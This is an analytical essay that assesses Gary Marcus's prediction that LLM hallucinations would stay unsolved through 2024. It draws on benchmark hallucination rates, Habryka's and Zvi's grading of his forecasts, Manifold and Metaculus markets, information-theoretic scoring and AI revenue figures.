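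Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, the same measure that gave GPT-4o 98% on SimpleQA. Gemini 4 Carbon failed to answer 42% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate of 11% means that it answered a little under 5% of all questions wrongly. It declined or only partly answered more than a third. Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, was more cautious, with 48% correct and only about 2% wrong. Google had released both models only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them.

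On this test, both Gemini models would meet a 10% limit on errors if users accept so many unanswered questions. Their results show that a leading model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong and still answer about half of a difficult set. No model that Wei and colleagues tested on SimpleQA in 2024 came close to that, although the two tests use different questions and their scores aren't directly comparable.

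Other leading models still guess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had hallucination rates of 50% in October. Claude Fable 5.1 then had the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 68%, but its overall score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of all questions wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) had earlier compared it with Claude Fable 5 on the old version of the test and found that Fable 5.1's extra correct answers and extra hallucinations cancelled out in the overall score.

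The newest models continue this pattern. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, ranks second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on AA-Omniscience. When GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time, rather than declining or answering in part. This hallucination rate is up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

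## Objections to the grade and the replies to them

Around the start of 2025, Marcus gave himself full marks on his seven predictions. In mid-2025 he asked Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, to critique that grade, and Habryka gave the predictions 3.25 points out of 7. The blogger Zvi discussed Habryka's score soon afterward in *AI #123*, at the start of July.

### Habryka's grading

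Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version better described 2024. The opposite of "Price wars", for example, was that AI companies wouldn't have to keep cutting prices to stay competitive. The method is useful for predictions this short because the grader has to imagine what failure would have looked like.

| Prediction | Habryka's score | His reason |
|---|---|---|
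| 7-10 GPT-4 level models | 0.35 | There were more than 20, from more than 10 companies |
| No massive advance | 0 | Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price, if less than he had expected |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | Competition was real, but the leading companies kept their places |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | "True, unambiguously" |
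| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | "Extremely false" |
| Modest profits, split 7-10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia and others made very large profits, and few companies shared them |

Habryka thought a total of 4 was defensible and 5 would be a stretch. Zvi mostly agreed and called the list about half right.

Neither of them saw any need to argue about hallucinations. The opposite of Marcus's prediction is that somebody found a robust solution in 2024, and hardly anyone would say that. But "robust solution" is undefined in both versions, so inverting the prediction doesn't make it more precise.

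Marcus called the grading "incredibly uncharitable" and a case of motivated reasoning. He objected most to the zero for "No massive advance". He said that nearly everyone had expected GPT-5 soon, and that he had taken a risk by explicitly using its absence as a measure. He had a point, since forecasters in January 2024 gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of appearing by the end of the year. But he had mentioned GPT-5 only in parentheses, after the broader claim that there would be no massive advance.

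Several people who read the exchange advised Marcus to make his next predictions more precise. One pointed out that a tweet can link to a longer post that sets out the terms, and that a forecaster can use numbers or borrow a question that a forecasting site has already defined. Another reader suggested that the two men knew different people, so a forecast of seven to ten GPT-4 level models had looked bold to Marcus's peers and timid to Habryka's.

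In March 2026, davegoldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to score 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* concluded that Marcus was more often right than wrong where the evidence could be checked, but no human verified the verdicts. In a discussion reproduced by frontpage, the compiler conceded that it is circular to have an LLM score claims about LLMs. The dataset is therefore weak evidence for Marcus, especially on hallucinations.

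### Whether the wording was too vague to fail

Because Marcus named no error rate, he could have cited any false statement by any chatbot on 31 December as confirmation of his prediction. People who bet on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* had the same difficulty. The question was on Manifold, where users bet play money on questions that other users write and settle. Its creator started from Emily Bender's remark that the problem isn't fixable, and promised to judge at the end of 2025 whether it still existed.

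Traders asked who would decide, whether one good model was enough, and whether an LLM with other software attached still counted as an LLM. They also asked about a system that makes things up less often than people do. One trader doubted that everyone would ever agree that the problem was solved, and wrote that Marcus would still say "Look, I made the computer do the thing" even if models stopped hallucinating 99% of the time.

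The creator suggested settling the question as yes if there was a reputable report of a 95% reduction in hallucinations, and as no if the creator could copy somebody's prompt and get a hallucination. Another trader asked which model the reduction should be measured against.

These rules can give opposite results. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and its successor gets 0.5% wrong, a 95% cut that satisfies the rule about reductions. A person who asks the successor 200 questions still has about a 63% chance of getting at least one false answer, and over 99% with 1,000 questions. Somebody would soon post a prompt that produced a false answer, and the creator could copy it.

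Marcus's prediction also lacks a threshold, but it could still have clearly failed. If a company had released a model in December 2024 that answered most SimpleQA questions and got only 1% wrong, few people would have said Marcus was right. The leading models got 36% or more wrong. A missing threshold matters most when the result is close to where people might reasonably set it, and on hard questions the 2024 results weren't close. They were much closer for summaries of short texts, so a critic who cared only about that task could fairly complain that Marcus never said whether it counted.

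The vagueness may also lead to disputes over later predictions. In mid-2025 Marcus published nine predictions for 2029, including that "pure LLMs" will still hallucinate, although other architectures may do better. Zvi asked what this meant. If Marcus meant any rate above zero, Zvi thought the prediction would probably hold even for superhuman AI and wouldn't matter much. If Marcus meant a rate not much lower than today's, Zvi disagreed and wanted a number. A Manifold user who set up a market on the nine predictions called Marcus's grades for 2024 "somewhat debatable" and planned to settle the market by general consensus instead.

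A more precise version of the hallucination forecast already existed when Marcus posted his tweet. In June 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus had opened the question *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023), with GPT-4 at its release as the baseline and a deadline of 30 June 2025. Metaculus resolved it as "No".

The State of AI Report's *Predictions*, an annual set of forecasts about the field, requires every forecast to include a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Its publishers grade themselves, as Marcus did, but they give a reason for each verdict. They counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among their ten forecasts from 2025. They may have chosen harder questions than Marcus did, but his loose wording probably also contributed to his perfect score.

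### Whether the prediction was too safe to earn credit

Zvi gave Marcus the point on hallucinations but said that it was not among "the boldest of predictions". A forecaster deserves little credit for predicting something that everyone already expects. Information theory offers a way to measure this. If a person gives an outcome the probability p, then learning that it happened provides this many bits of information:

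$$I = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

For someone who was already 95% sure that hallucinations would remain unsolved through 2024, Marcus's correct prediction carried about 0.07 bits of information. A correct call on a coin toss carries 1 bit, about fourteen times as much.

Few people recorded a probability for exactly this outcome, but Manifold's traders forecast a similar one. At one point they gave a 20% chance that hallucinations would be fixed by the end of 2025, according to the related markets listed on Manifold's *How Will the LLM Hallucination Problem Be Solved?*. They should have thought a fix by the end of 2024 no more likely than that, which implies a probability of at least 80% for the outcome Marcus predicted. By their estimate, that outcome carried at most 0.32 bits of information.

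By comparison, forecasters who gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of arriving in 2024 gained about 2 bits of information when it didn't. Marcus's riskiest prediction was probably the one about GPT-5, which is part of the item that Habryka scored at zero.

How much credit Marcus earned also depends on the probability he would have given. If he had said 95%, he would have scored about a quarter of a bit better than a forecaster who said 80%. He gave no number, so nobody can score him this way.

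A reader who instead trusted optimists such as Reid Hoffman or Mustafa Suleyman, and put 80% on a robust solution, would have learned 2.3 bits of information when none appeared. But most of the optimists' forecasts were compatible with Marcus's, so they disagreed with him less than their tone suggests.

The Metaculus question is better evidence that informed people expected rapid progress. Forecasters at one point put the chance of a fivefold reduction by June 2025 at 80%, but they had lowered it to 10% by the time the question closed. Metaculus also scores the crowd's forecasts over the whole life of a question. A constant forecast that gives probability p to the eventual outcome scores 100 × (1 + log₂ p) points. The crowd scored −85.7, the same as if it had given "No" a probability of about 28% throughout.

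These forecasters were therefore badly surprised, by nearly 1.9 bits on average. A person could expect a fivefold reduction and still agree with Marcus that no robust solution was coming, so their surprise doesn't directly count in his favor. But it does support his broader complaint that people expected hallucinations to decline faster than they did. Marcus didn't say whether he meant that some hallucinations would remain, which was a safe prediction, or that they would remain common, which was somewhat riskier.

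### What a yes-or-no grade hides

A prediction that the problem won't be solved gets the same grade whether models improve a lot or not at all. The technology journalist Casey Newton objected to this kind of criticism in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, December 2024). He agreed with Marcus that nobody could guarantee an honest answer from a chatbot, but thought it beyond argument that chatbots were "much more honest and more helpful" than two years earlier. He accused skeptics of "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while its developers raised the ceiling. He cited as evidence GPT-4's correct answers to the prompts Marcus had used to embarrass earlier models.

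Marcus replied by email that developers may have trained newer models on the exact examples he had published. Such a model can pass the published test and still fail slight variations of it. He wanted critics to distinguish fixing a particular error from building a system that no longer makes that kind of error.

This is a good reply, and it can be tested by changing the examples. One Manifold trader described a fairly reliable way to do that, which was to reword a well-known trick question so that the trick is gone. Leading models, including GPT-4o, would often still answer the original question. But Marcus's reply doesn't show that the improvement was illusory, because SimpleQA's questions were new in 2024 and the share that OpenAI's models got wrong still fell between the spring and the autumn.

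In February 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objected that Marcus had tested an older model. Marcus had asked ChatGPT a series of questions, found mistakes in its answers and concluded that the excitement about human-level AI was a case of "the madness of crowds". He had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Todd repeated some of the questions with the newer o1, which he paid $20 a month to access.

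Marcus had asked for a table of all the US states with their population, area and median household income. GPT-4o left some states out, while o1 listed all 50. When Todd asked for extra columns for population density and the number of vowels in each state's name, o1 seemed to handle those too. Todd acknowledged that the data probably still contained some mistakes, as he would expect from most human assistants, but said the errors Marcus had reported were gone.

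Todd was right that a critic who wants to show what AI can't do should test the best model available. But hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and by Newton's account only millions paid for AI, so the free version was a reasonable choice for showing what most users got. Todd's test is also weak evidence about hallucination. Missing states and miscounted vowels are mostly failures of completeness and counting, and he didn't report checking every figure in the table. In OpenAI's tests, o1 still gave false answers to a sizable share of questions about people. Todd's criticism therefore weakens Marcus's evidence more than it weakens the prediction.

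A yes-or-no grade also can't show how far a model reduces errors by declining to answer. Another Manifold trader imagined a system that answers 80% of questions correctly, gets 0.1% wrong and says it doesn't know the rest. He thought it would be more useful than one that gets 99% right and 1% wrong, and asked whether it would count as a solution. A second trader agreed that fewer errors were worth some lost answers, but thought 80% was too low. The grade "still no robust solution" doesn't address their disagreement, which was about what users need.

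### From hallucinations to economic impact

Marcus cared about hallucinations partly because of the consequences he expected. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (2023), he argued that if hallucinations aren't fixable, generative AI probably won't earn a trillion dollars a year; if it doesn't earn that much, it probably won't have the impact people expect; and if it won't have that impact, governments and investors shouldn't plan as though it will. He also warned that the bubble "could easily burst" if nobody solved the problem soon.

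The first step also depends on the premise that customers won't spend very large sums on software that makes things up. Marcus himself made an exception for programmers, whom he expected to stay happy with generative AI because they are trained to find and fix its errors. But he thought coding and marketing copy were too small a market to justify the industry's valuations. The same reasoning applies wherever checking an answer takes much less work than producing it, so unsolved hallucinations limit some uses far more than others.

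Habryka's harshest verdict was on Marcus's prediction of "Modest lasting corporate adoption". He marked it "Extremely false" because companies everywhere, even in slow-moving industries, were rushing to put AI into their products, and he struggled to imagine faster adoption. Marcus replied that many corporations had tried AI but that "proofs of concept are not adoption", and that surveys had found companies disappointed with their returns. Some commenters sided with Marcus. One pointed out that general-purpose AI is supposed to work without a company having to rebuild everything around it, so widespread attempts to adopt it don't show that it is succeeding.

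The distinction was fair at the end of 2024, when nobody could know how much of the adoption would last. It is harder to maintain now. By spring 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $25 billion and Anthropic's was about $19–20 billion, more than companies and consumers are likely to spend on experiments alone.

Those sums come to about $45 billion a year, less than a twentieth of a trillion, so the literal claim about revenue in Marcus's 2023 argument still stands. But he had put the industry's 2023 revenue at a rumored few hundred million dollars and called thousandfold growth "mighty speculative". Two companies alone have since reached at least fifty times the 2023 figure, while their models still hallucinated.

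In November 2026, after a sharp fall in the markets, Marcus wrote that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". But share prices can fall for many reasons, including valuations that were too high even for a useful product. The fall would support his 2023 argument only if customers were leaving because of unreliable answers.

Marcus's advice to governments depends less on hallucinations than he made it sound. In 2023 he feared that governments would neglect consumer protection and risk conflict with China for the sake of a technology that might disappoint. Both would be reasons for caution even if AI succeeded. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his reply to Newton, he accepted that society should prepare now for much more dangerous AI, even if there were only a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns.
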